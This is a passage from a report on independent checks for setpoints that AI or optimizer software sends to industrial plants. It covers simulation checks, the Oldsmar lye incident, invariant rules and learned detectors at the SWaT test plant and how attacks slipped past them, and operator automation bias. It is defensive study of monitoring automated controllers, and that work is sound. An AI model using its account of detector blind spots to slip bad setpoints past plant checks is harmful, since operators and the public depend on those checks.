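A plant can reduce the overlap by running its own simulator on site, with a model that different engineers built from different data. A simple model may be enough. For the tank, it needs only the floor area, the flows and the valve's closing time. The plant can also compare each prediction with what happens next. At an inflow of 1.88 m³/min, the model predicts a level of 3.94 m after 5 minutes. If the gauge reads 3.99 m, the outflow is probably lower than the model assumes, and the filter needs a wider margin until someone finds out why. This comparison wouldn't reveal a gauge that always reads 10 cm low, because the measured rise would still be correct.

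### Computing time

A simulation has to finish while its result is still useful. In *OperAItor*, GPT-5 nano averaged 21 seconds per decision without a check and 167 seconds with simulation when it could act every 5 minutes. A Mistral model running on a local computer averaged 405 seconds, or nearly 7 minutes, with simulation. In the fastest scenario, a pump failure, the plant stopped about 7 minutes after the fault when nobody intervened. The researchers paused the simulated plant during each decision, so these delays did not affect the number of stops, but in a running plant some correct actions would have come too late.

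In the heater experiment, decisions took an average of 34 seconds on the real heaters and 12 seconds in simulation. The real heaters kept changing temperature while the model revised its proposals, so the readings no longer matched the expected values and the model needed more retries. A simulator can partly correct for this by starting from the state it predicts for the moment the action will take effect.

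The check also needs a rule for what happens if it runs out of time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that test whole sequences of commands while the system runs and use a stored safe sequence if the test takes too long. A predictive safety filter can use its last backup plan in the same way. If timeouts are frequent, the plant will reject many good setpoints because the computer is slow. The same paper recommends Simplex for systems with little computing power, partly because safety filters can chatter, switching rapidly between intervening and not intervening.

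If an optimizer sends a setpoint every 15 minutes, a simulation that takes two or three minutes is acceptable, but simpler checks are still attractive. Joo and Kim's checking code used no forward simulation, but it enforced a waiting time between setpoint changes, which gives the plant time to respond before the next one.

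## Water treatment: the Oldsmar dosing change and a test plant for consistency checks

One of the best-known bad setpoints in a working plant could be recognized without a simulation. Oldsmar, Florida, a city of nearly 15,000 people, purifies well water in a plant that can treat 2 million gallons (about 7,600 m³) a day. According to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021), the plant adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to control acidity and remove metals. On February 5, 2021, someone raised the lye setpoint from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million (ppm).

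*Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021) is the first official account. At 8:00 a.m., someone briefly connected to the plant's computer from outside. This caused no concern because supervisors often did the same. At 1:30 p.m., a remote user connected for three to five minutes, opened several functions and raised the lye setting. An operator saw the change and immediately reversed it.

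### Doubts about the intrusion

It is now uncertain whether anyone broke in. Four days after the event, WaterISAC, an information-sharing center for water utilities, raised the possibility in *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021) that an authorized user meant to enter 110 or 111 but forgot to delete the last two zeros of the old value. Typing 111 in front of those zeros gives exactly 11,100.

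Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, went further in Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), calling it a "non-event" that took two minutes to resolve. He said the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and thought the employee credited with catching the change had probably caused it. In its own statement, reported in CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, the FBI said only that it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop that its case was still open.

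The case is relevant to setpoint limits even though no version of these events involved a remote optimizer. A controller treats 11,100 ppm the same way whoever sends it, and an optimizer could send a similar value after a unit error. A limit depends only on the value sent, so it would have worked equally well against an intruder and a typing mistake.

### Checks that would have stopped 11,100 ppm

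Suppose the plant had limits of 50 and 150 ppm, or a rate limit of 10 ppm per hour. The table shows what each check would have done if no operator had stepped in.

| Check | Lye setpoint after the request for 11,100 ppm |
|---|---|
| Limits that reject | Stays at 100 ppm |
| Limits that clamp | 150 ppm |
| Rate limit alone | 340 ppm after 24 hours, 460 ppm after 36 hours |
| Watchdog alone | 11,100 ppm at once, because the value is fresh |

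The times in the third row come from the sheriff's estimate, reported in FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*, that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system. The limits would have allowed a setting of 110 or 111 ppm, which WaterISAC thought a user might have intended.

Peterson writes that testing entries from the operator's screen against valid ranges would certainly have prevented the incident. A gateway that checks only an optimizer's messages would have missed this value, though, because it came through the operator's screen. Wypior, in notes on the Top 20 list, recommends putting such limits in the PLC's code where possible instead of in scripts on the screen.

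In notes on the Top 20 list, Wypior calls the entry physically impossible, and a rough calculation shows why it probably was. At the plant's full output, a dose of 100 ppm by weight takes about 760 kg of lye a day, and 11,100 ppm would take about 84 tonnes. A pump sized for normal dosing could not deliver that much, so the true concentration would have stayed far below the setpoint.

CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021), a joint advisory with the FBI and other agencies, recommends using such physical restrictions deliberately. Its examples include the sizes of the chemical pump and reservoir and the gearing on valves. These restrictions work even if an intruder controls every computer in the plant. At Oldsmar's full flow, a pump that delivers at most 1,500 kg of lye a day can't raise the dose above about 200 ppm. But at a quarter of that flow, the same pump could raise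 the dose to about 800 ppm, so its size has to suit the lowest flow as well as the highest.

### The pH alarms downstream

Lye raises the water's pH, and Braithwaite said in KPBS's *FBI Called In After Hacker Tries To Poison Tampa-Area City's Water* (2021) that pH alarms throughout the system would also have alerted staff quickly. The event didn't test this because, according to the CISA advisory, staff corrected the dose before the control software detected the change and raised an alarm.

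A pH alarm responds only to lye that is already in the water, and it depends on a working sensor. In June 2021, a customer in Oxford, Massachusetts, reported slippery water in the shower and a skin rash. According to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* (2022), a faulty valve had let about eight gallons (30 liters) of undiluted potassium hydroxide, another strong alkali, into a pipe at the treatment plant. The plant's pH probe failed to detect it, so no alarm sounded and the pumps kept running. The water in parts of the town reached a pH of 10 or 11, while the normal range is 7 to 7.5.

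No check on setpoints could have prevented this, because the valve malfunctioned without any bad setpoint. But the same probe failure would have disabled the downstream alarm if the setpoint had been bad. The state required the company to maintain its pH analyzers and keep a log of alarm tests.

### Physical relations in a test plant

A check with limits of 50 and 150 ppm accepts a setpoint of 140 ppm even when the correct value is 100 ppm. Catching this error requires information about the plant. Much of the published evidence on checks that use such information comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that treats about five gallons (19 liters) of water a minute. Researchers use it to study attacks on control systems and ways to detect them.

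*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes the test plant's six stages. Raw water enters a tank, then passes through chemical dosing, fine filtration, ultraviolet treatment and reverse osmosis. The last stage stores the water and cleans the filters. PLCs control each stage. In the first, for example, a PLC opens the inlet valve when the tank's level falls to a low mark and closes it when the level reaches a high mark.

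Adepu and Mathur wrote rules, called invariants, that describe how a working plant must behave. Some apply only in certain states. If the inlet valve is open, for instance, the flowmeter next to it must show water moving. Others always apply, such as the rule that a tank's level changes by inflow minus outflow:

predicted level = previous level + (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

Engineers can take the tank's dimensions from its design documents. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) explains that they can also work out the expected change in level from the commands to the valve and pump. The check compares this prediction with the level gauge, averages the differences over several readings and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

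### A tank balance with numbers

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 1.5 m², an inflow of 2.4 m³ per hour and an outflow of 1.5 m³ per hour. The difference of 0.9 m³ per hour raises the level by 0.6 m per hour, or 10 mm per minute. The level starts at 600 mm, and the check has a threshold of 5 mm. The table compares a working gauge with a stuck one and one whose readings drift downward by 1 mm per minute.

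| Minute | Predicted level | Healthy gauge | Stuck gauge | Drifting gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 mm | 611 mm | 600 mm | 609 mm |
| 2 | 620 mm | 619 mm | 600 mm | 618 mm |
| 3 | 630 mm | 632 mm | 600 mm | 627 mm |
| 4 | 640 mm | 639 mm | 600 mm | 636 mm |
| 5 | 650 mm | 651 mm | 600 mm | 645 mm |
| Average difference | | 1.2 mm | 30 mm | 3 mm |

The stuck gauge triggers the alarm. All its readings are within the tank's normal range, so a range check would have missed the fault. An optimizer using readings from this gauge might keep increasing the inflow until the tank overflowed.

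The drifting gauge passes. Over 30 minutes, its average difference would grow to 15.5 mm, so a longer comparison would catch it. But small flowmeter errors also accumulate. If the inflow meter reads 2% high, the average difference reaches about 8 mm over 30 minutes even though the level gauge is fine, which would trigger a false alarm at a 5 mm threshold. Raising the threshold to 10 mm for the longer comparison would avoid this false alarm and still catch the drifting gauge.

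The threshold can also come from data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) used software to find the rules in a recording of normal operation. Each rule's threshold was 1.5 times the error that only 0.1% of normal readings exceeded. In one recorded manipulation, a level reading fell by 1 mm a second while the metered flows were filling the tank, which broke the tank's balance rule.

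Most of these rules only raise alarms, and Adepu and Mathur do not say what a plant should do next. A plant with a remote optimizer could refuse any new setpoint that depends on the suspect gauge, and switch to its fallback if the alarm continued. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) suggests using the rules more directly at SWaT, to override any command to open a tank's inlet valve when the level is already above its high mark.

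### Detection rates for the rules

Adepu and Mathur first tested their rules against manipulations they had designed themselves. Outside teams then tried to disrupt the plant at two public events. At the second event, a copy of the rules also ran on data from the historian, the plant's archive of readings. Nijsse and colleagues later applied their own rules to a recording of earlier attacks on the same plant.

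| Test | Manipulations detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adepu and Mathur, own tests | 33 of 37 | 89% |
| Outside teams, 2016 | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Outside teams, 2017, rules in the PLCs | 21 of 31 | 68% |
| Outside teams, 2017, rules at the historian | 24 of 31 | 77% |
| Nijsse and colleagues, five rules | 12 of 35 | 34% |
| Nijsse and colleagues, nine rules | 20 of 35 | 57% |

The rules did noticeably worse against outsiders, which supports the need for test cases from people who didn't write the rules. But some of the misses matter little for setpoints. Six of the eight misses in 2016 didn't disturb the water treatment while the observers were watching, and one of those only blanked an operator's screen. In the other two, something went wrong at the plant that no rule covered, involving a filter-cleaning valve in one case and a chemical dosing pump in the other.

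Coverage also explains much of the difference between the last two rows of the table. Adding four rules raised detections from 12 to 20. Nijsse and colleagues also cite an audit by Cho and colleagues in which mined rules flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks, partly because some attacks affected stages that lacked the necessary meters. On HAI, a test system with a boiler and steam turbine, the software found only three weak rules, which accepted every batch of data, genuine or fabricated. Plants without tanks or frequently switched pumps may therefore need different relations, such as heat balances.

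A few of the 2016 manipulations changed setpoints. The rules detected the two altered tank-level setpoints and a change to chemical dosing, because the new setpoints differed from those stored in the rules. This test suits a plant whose setpoints rarely change, but it would flag every update from a remote optimizer. To avoid this, the plant would have to replace the stored values with permitted ranges, which would turn the test into an ordinary limit check.

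### False alarms from the rules

False alarms were rare, and Adepu and Mathur saw none during normal operation after the 2017 event. They could not rule out false alarms during the events because nobody recorded the alarms from unsuccessful attempts.

They also describe a borderline case in which one of SWaT's valves sometimes opened much more slowly than it should, which could set off an alarm. They do not count this as a false alarm, since the plant really was behaving abnormally. A setpoint check can sensibly refuse a setpoint that needs the slow valve, but refusing every setpoint in the plant because of that valve would block many good ones.

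Nijsse and colleagues applied their rules to 25 genuine data sets from SWaT and two other water systems and rejected none. However, they judged each set as a whole and allowed up to 1% of its readings to break a rule. In the worst set, 0.51% did. At that rate, a plant that received a setpoint from an optimizer every 15 minutes and refused it whenever the latest reading broke a rule would block about one good setpoint every two days. Requiring several violations in a row would block fewer good setpoints but delay the detection of real faults.

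### Learned detectors

A learned detector finds such relations without engineers writing them out. It typically trains on a recording of normal operation, then predicts or reconstructs each new set of readings and raises an alarm when its error is large. Researchers often test these detectors on a recording from SWaT. *INVARLLM* (2024), which uses a language model to find physical rules, describes the recording as seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, and gives the share of attack readings as 12.14%.

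*Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) reports that its best network detected 25 of 34 anomalies and raised seven false alarms in four days. The average detection delay was 11% of the anomaly's length, or a little over two minutes for a 20-minute disturbance. That is fast enough to hold back the next setpoint but not one that the plant has already accepted.

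Most papers instead report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attack readings that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 2018 network had a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.696, which gives an F1 of about 0.81. Reported F1 scores have risen since. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) lists several detectors with scores between 0.87 and 0.89. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 0.926 to 0.975 for five types of detector. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports about 0.98 for a detector that uses only ten of the plant's signals and is meant to be small enough for a PLC.

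### Problems with the scores

These scores can make a detector look more useful than it is, partly because F1 counts readings, so long attacks dominate it, as the 2018 paper warns. Suppose a recording contains a ten-hour attack, as SWaT's does, and nine ten-minute attacks. A detector that finds only the long one has a recall of 87%, although it missed nine attacks out of ten.

Another problem is a scoring method called point-adjust, which credits a detector with finding an entire attack if it flags any one of the attack's readings. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) criticizes this method because random guesses can score well. Suppose every attack lasts 600 readings and a program flags one reading in a hundred at random. The program has a 99.8% chance of flagging each attack at least once. If attacks make up 12% of the recording, as at SWaT, its F1 score is about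 0.96.

The papers are also hard to compare because they report different numbers of attacks in the SWaT data (34, 35, 36 or 41), and the 2021 survey found that almost none stated which version of the data they had used.

The large share of attacks also inflates a detector's precision. The best detector in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* had a precision of 0.989 and a recall of 0.961. With attacks in 12% of readings, about 0.15% of normal readings cause a false alarm. If only one reading in a thousand were bad, the same detector would still catch 96% of the bad readings, but about 60% of its alarms would be false.

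Normal changes in equipment can be even more disruptive. Between SWaT's normal week and the attack days, its chemical analyzers drifted by up to 18 standard deviations as reagents ran down and probes got dirty. Nijsse and colleagues' detector had an F1 score of only 0.27 because of this drift and a numerical error in the software. The score rose to 0.76 after they removed the analyzers from the data and fixed the error. They also left the analyzers out of their physical rules, so the rules couldn't use pH to check a dosing setpoint like the one at Oldsmar.

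### Honest errors by an optimizer

All these detection rates are for deliberate manipulations, many of which falsified readings or operated equipment at the wrong time. They do not measure how often the same checks would catch an optimizer's errors, because a setpoint can be bad without violating any physical relation. If an optimizer sets the target tank level to 900 mm when 700 mm would be better, the valve opens, the level rises at the predicted rate and every rule holds. A lye setpoint of 140 ppm likewise leaves the flows and tank levels in balance.

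The evidence is more relevant to optimizer mistakes caused by bad sensor data. The tank balance detects a stuck reading whether the gauge has failed or an intruder has falsified its output. Adepu and Mathur could not tell these causes apart, but a local check doesn't depend on the cause, because a setpoint based on that gauge is unreliable either way.

A check on the lye setpoint itself would need a relation between dose and pH. Suppose the plant's records show that 100 ppm normally brings the water to a pH of 8.0 and 140 ppm to 8.9, and the plant's maximum is 8.5. The check could then reject 140 ppm. If the incoming water became more acidic, 140 ppm might be right, so the check would also need the incoming pH to avoid a false rejection. No SWaT study tested a check like this on an optimizer's setpoints.

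Such a check would have the same weakness as the alarm in Oxford. If the pH probe read too low, the optimizer would raise the lye dose and the check would pass it. The chiller sensors that disagreed by 2 °F caused a similar problem in the Trane trials. A second instrument that works differently gives better protection. *Quantifying Attacker Capability Via Model Checking Multiple Properties* (2018) includes a rule that the level and pressure sensors in a SWaT tank must agree. Water 600 mm deep exerts a pressure of about 5.9 kPa at the bottom. If the level gauge always read 100 mm low, the tank balance would still hold, but the measured pressure would be about 1 kPa higher than the level reading implied.

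Adepu and Mathur argue that rules covering several stages are hard to evade, because false readings would have to agree with many sensors at once. An ordinary fault can still affect several readings together. In 2017, the rules missed all four cases in which someone interrupted the connection between the sensors and a PLC for a few seconds. The PLC kept the last values it had received, and the rules used those same values. A watchdog on the optimizer's messages would not detect this, since fresh setpoints could keep arriving while the readings behind them were old. The plant therefore needs a separate timer on its sensor data, and should reject new setpoints when the readings stop updating.

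## Operator confirmation and how often people catch wrong advice

The operator at Oldsmar reversed a bad setpoint after it had taken effect. Operator confirmation lets a person reject such a setpoint before equipment acts on it. However, that person may approve a bad setpoint because the many before it were good.

### What the operator sees

At the chilled-water plant, a request might appear as "Chilled water: 7 °C now, 9 °C proposed", with buttons to accept or reject it. To judge it, the operator might check the humidity, the temperature in the warmest rooms and the list of equipment under repair. This could take 30 seconds if everything is on one screen, and much longer if it isn't.

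Some interfaces offer more help. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a support panel for a simulated formaldehyde plant. The panel displays the likely root cause of a fault and a short list of steps, even before the alarm sounds. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a replica of a power-grid control room showed recommendations as text on a large monitor. The operator could test a change in a separate copy of the simulation before making it in the simulated live grid, and could ignore the advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers grid operators several plans for relieving congestion. Comparing plans takes more thought than pressing "accept", but all the plans may contain the same error.

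The software can also change setpoints by itself while an operator supervises and can reverse a change or end remote control. The two arrangements differ most when nobody responds. If the operator is away for an hour, a plant that requires confirmation stays at 7 °C and loses some savings, while a supervised plant applies all 12 of that hour's setpoints, good or bad, unless another check stops them. Google switched from confirmation to supervision in 2018, when its controller took over from operators who had applied recommendations by hand.

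### Experiments at a simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested decision support with 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three used on-screen procedures alone, and 25 also had an AI system that recommended actions. Each participant dealt with three faults: a pressure control failure in a tank, a nitrogen supply failure and a cooling fault that could overheat the reactor.

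The AI system checked some of its own advice before displaying it. A model based on the plant's physics gave a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³ per hour, and a learned controller gave an exact value, such as 5.6. If the exact value was outside the range, the participant saw only the range.

The table gives the average time before participants took the first step in the procedure, which was usually to switch a control to manual.

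| Fault | Without AI support | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Reactor cooling | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The difference in the last row may be due to chance. Both groups rated their overall workload about the same on a standard questionnaire, though participants with AI support felt less frustrated.

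The researchers also interrupted the runs to ask participants what the plant was doing and what would happen next. Participants with AI support scored lower on these questions, although a questionnaire after each run showed no difference. They may have acted faster while understanding less about the plant, which would make it harder for them to judge the next recommendation.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used the same simulator with 92 participants in four groups and analyzed data from 87. With AI support, participants again reacted faster to the two easier faults, and fewer alarms went off. The support helped little with the reactor fault, and the error rate did not change significantly for any of the three faults. A simpler aid, which filtered out less important alarms, reduced errors during the reactor fault, when many alarms sounded at once.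 The two studies may share some participants, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Neither study describes giving participants deliberately wrong advice, so the results show how people use generally good advice but not how many bad setpoints an operator would catch.

### One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

An older experiment did include wrong advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the student had to find its cause and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis, and a fourth group worked without one.

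The students practiced for several hours beforehand. The researchers warned those with an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. For most faults, opening two to four readings was enough to check the diagnosis.

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours, followed by a wrong one.

| Support | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|
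| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and a list of repair steps | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, with automatic repair after confirmation | 5 of 14 |
| None | 1 of 14 |

In total, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, so as a local check they had a miss rate of 43%. The differences between the three aids could be due to chance, but the last row shows that trained students could usually diagnose this fault without advice.

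Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to find it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing. A plant therefore can't confirm that an operator reviewed a setpoint properly by recording which screens they opened.

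The aid was still useful overall. When its advice was right, students with an aid diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, while students without one diagnosed about 91% correctly. At these rates, a student with an aid would make about 0.4 errors over the 19 faults, compared with about 1.7 for a student without one. Assuming students caught the same share of its errors, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did better on their own.

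*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a follow-up with 88 students in which 9 of 44 followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. The other 44 had seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session, and only two of them followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

### Automation bias since the 1990s

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996 for using a computer's output as a substitute for careful checking. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote that it can lead people to follow wrong advice, either because they don't look for other information or because they give it too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review connected the bias to complacency, in which people stop paying enough attention to a machine that usually works. Some of the students found the contradictory readings but apparently didn't take them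 in, which suggests another cause.

Later research supports the concept of automation bias, but the effect varies widely in size. In two earlier studies with the capsule simulation, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs.

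Two studies found fairly low rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed it in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

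*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with high trust in an AI system were more likely to rely on it when they shouldn't, while those with low trust were more likely to ignore good advice. Asking operators to confirm setpoints can therefore also lead them to reject correct ones.

Experienced operators probably catch more than 57% of bad setpoints if they examine each one as carefully as the students did. But the students saw one wrong diagnosis in 19, and a good optimizer may make errors far less often. A short experiment also can't reproduce weeks of approving correct values.

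### Reviewing 288 setpoints a day

An optimizer that sends a value every five minutes sends 288 a day. If operators spend 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take 2.4 hours a day and interrupt their other work every five minutes.

If one setpoint in a thousand is bad, the plant receives a bad one about every three and a half days. If four operators share the shifts equally, each sees one about every two weeks, after approving roughly a thousand good ones, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

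The next table applies the catch rates from the capsule experiments to this plant.

| Experiment | Share caught | Average time between missed bad setpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, after 18 correct diagnoses | 57% | 8 days |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, no earlier error | 80% | 17 days |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, one earlier error | 95% | 11 weeks |

Without any check, a bad setpoint would take effect every three and a half days, so even the lowest catch rate would stop more than half of the bad setpoints. But students in an experiment know that someone is measuring their performance, and an operator near the end of a night shift may do worse.

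If the operators also reject 1% of good setpoints, they block almost three good ones a day, or ten for every bad one the plant receives. In normal operation this does little harm, because the old setpoint stays in force for only another five minutes.

These numbers also make acceptance rates hard to interpret. An operator who approves everything has an acceptance rate of 100%, barely higher than the 99.9% of one who rejects every bad setpoint and no others. Override rates are also hard to interpret, because an operator may override a setpoint that is wrong or one that is merely inconvenient during a repair. The rates become useful when operators record their reasons, as Merck's operators did for some of Phaidra's recommendations, and an engineer later judges whether each decision was right.

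### Asking only about large changes

The simplest way to reduce the load on operators is to request their approval less often. For example, a plant could require approval only when a setpoint differs by more than 1 °C from the last one an operator approved. Measuring from the last approved value prevents an optimizer's small steps from adding up to a larger change without review.

If 5% of all setpoints and half of the bad ones exceed this threshold, the operator gets about 14 requests a day, which take seven minutes in total. About one request in a hundred is then bad, instead of one in a thousand.

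However, the other half of the bad setpoints get no review. Even if better attention raised the operator's catch rate from 57% to 90%, a bad setpoint would get through about every six days, compared with every eight when the operator reviewed everything. The change is worthwhile if the bad setpoints below the threshold do little harm or other checks catch them.

A plant could instead ask the operator about setpoints that an automatic check has refused. In the earlier example, where the check refuses about 385 setpoints a year, the operator would get roughly one request a day, and about one in eleven of those setpoints would be bad. The operator can approve some of the good setpoints, but may also approve a bad one. The plant should therefore allow operator approval only for refused setpoints near a limit, and never for a value like 400 °C.

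### Showing reasons and predicted effects

Explanations help only if operators read them. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), process experts skipped the detailed reasons and went straight to the recommendation. They wanted a one-sentence summary and rounded numbers, such as 165 bar instead of 166.8. The researchers removed the raw SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a result, after a reviewer who didn't know the method could not understand them.

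A short reason can help an operator catch an error if it includes the measurement behind the setpoint. An operator who reads "Raise chilled water to 12 °C because outdoor humidity is 0%" and can see rain through the window knows that a sensor has failed. The error would be harder to notice if the reason were only "to save energy", which sounds sensible on any day.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "what if" display that predicts the result of following a recommendation, but did not test one. As with an automatic simulation check, the prediction should come from a separate model on site, not the optimizer's own.

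The order in which operators see information may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Automated aids improved the pilots' decisions when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate the pilots did worse than with no aid. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the icing problem. This suggests showing the operator the plant's condition before the proposed setpoint.

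An interface can go further by making the operator enter an estimate before seeing the advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", which prompt people to think before they accept advice. The method might have helped the students, who usually diagnosed the last fault correctly when they had no aid. But it could also produce more false rejections. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to accept a suggestion, correct or not, that contradicted their first assessment. No operator will enter 288 estimates a day, so a plant would have to reserve the method for large changes.

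Operators may also approve setpoints they doubt if accepting takes one click but rejecting means filling in a form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. The plant can let operators reject a setpoint with one click and ask them for the reason afterwards.

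### Planting known-bad test values

The follow-up experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues is the best evidence here for testing operators with planted errors. An early mistake by the aid cut the share of students who followed later wrong advice from 20% to under 5%. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the mistake opened 97.4% of the readings needed to check correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted throughout the session, but the experiment didn't show whether it would last for weeks.

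If the chilled-water plant deliberately inserts one bad setpoint a day as a test, its operators see a bad value about every 19 hours instead of every three and a half days. The tests also measure how often operators catch bad values, which few plants know for any of their checks. If operators catch 24 of 30 test values, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%.

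The planted values have to resemble the errors the operator is meant to catch. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training. Those participants became better at noticing faults that triggered no alarm, but no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Similarly, an operator who practices on obvious errors, such as a setpoint of 400 °C, may not get better at spotting a less obvious one, such as 12 °C on a humid day.

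Planted values carry two risks. If an operator approves one, the software has to block it before it reaches the equipment, and if the block fails, the test becomes a real incident. Tests may also reduce trust too much. In the follow-up experiment, trust fell sharply after the early mistake and hadn't fully recovered after 15 correct diagnoses, and people with low trust tend to ignore good advice. Telling operators immediately that a value was a test might limit the loss of trust.

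### Waiting before a setpoint takes effect

A delay gives the operator time to object. In one version, the software announces a setpoint and applies it after, say, two minutes unless someone vetoes it.

Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others that tested a veto in an earlier version of the capsule simulation. Participants with the veto spent more time checking diagnoses than those who carried out the repairs themselves, and did better when the automation later failed completely. In the 2012 experiment, by contrast, the repair began as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis. Those students ordered the correct repair in an average of 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two groups with an aid, and skipped more of the necessary checks for the most complex faults.

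A possible explanation is that confirming quickly saves time, and a fixed delay removes this reason to hurry. But the 2002 groups also worked under different time pressure, and practice had a strong effect, so the result is uncertain.

With a veto, the setpoint takes effect even if nobody is watching. A plant could avoid this by requiring approval and waiting at least a minute after a setpoint arrives before applying it. That delay makes no difference to a chilled-water plant, but it matters more in an emergency, such as the simulated pump failure that stopped an acetone plant in about seven minutes.

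### What operators know that the software doesn't

The experiments leave out much of what an operator contributes, because everything the participants needed to know was on their screens. In a real plant, an operator may hear a pump rattle, a sign that vapor bubbles are forming in the water, and reject a setpoint that would speed up the pump. The operator may also know that a thermometer has read high since a technician bumped it, or that a valve sticks in cold weather. A consistency check can't use these facts unless someone has entered them.

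Some faults also need someone to go to the equipment. In the formaldehyde simulation, nobody could repair the cooling fault from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

An operator can have a good reason to reject advice even when it might be right. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that recommends replacing a pump because its pressure fluctuates. The operator has a spare ready and lets the old pump run to test the prediction. The operator can also raise the threshold for future warnings, and the software can respond to a rejection by prompting the operator to specify which data or rules to change. At a plant with a remote optimizer, one rejection could lead to a new limit that stops the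 same mistake every time.

Taking part in the work also keeps operators in practice for when they have to take over. In the 2012 experiment, students who carried out repairs themselves got better at keeping the oxygen level in range by hand, while those who only confirmed automatic repairs got slightly worse. Approving setpoints is therefore not enough to maintain manual skills, a concern Phister raised in 1959.

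Operators can use what they know without approving every setpoint. They learn most of it at particular moments, such as when a repair begins or a pump starts to rattle. If they have a right to intervene, they can then lower a limit, lock out the pump or switch to local control. However, they may not foresee which setpoint will matter. A contractor may start work on pump 2 in the afternoon, and the optimizer may try to start that pump at midnight, when a different operator is on duty. A confirmation request would come at the right moment, but the midnight operator would also need to know about the repair. If the afternoon operator marks pump 2 as unavailable in the control system, a consistency check can block the start whoever is on duty.

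## What official guidance and safety standards ask of local checks

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC) and seven partner agencies published voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology (control systems and the equipment they run). It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, but the agencies say owners may also apply it to systems that use older statistical methods or fixed logic.

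### The joint guidance of December 2025

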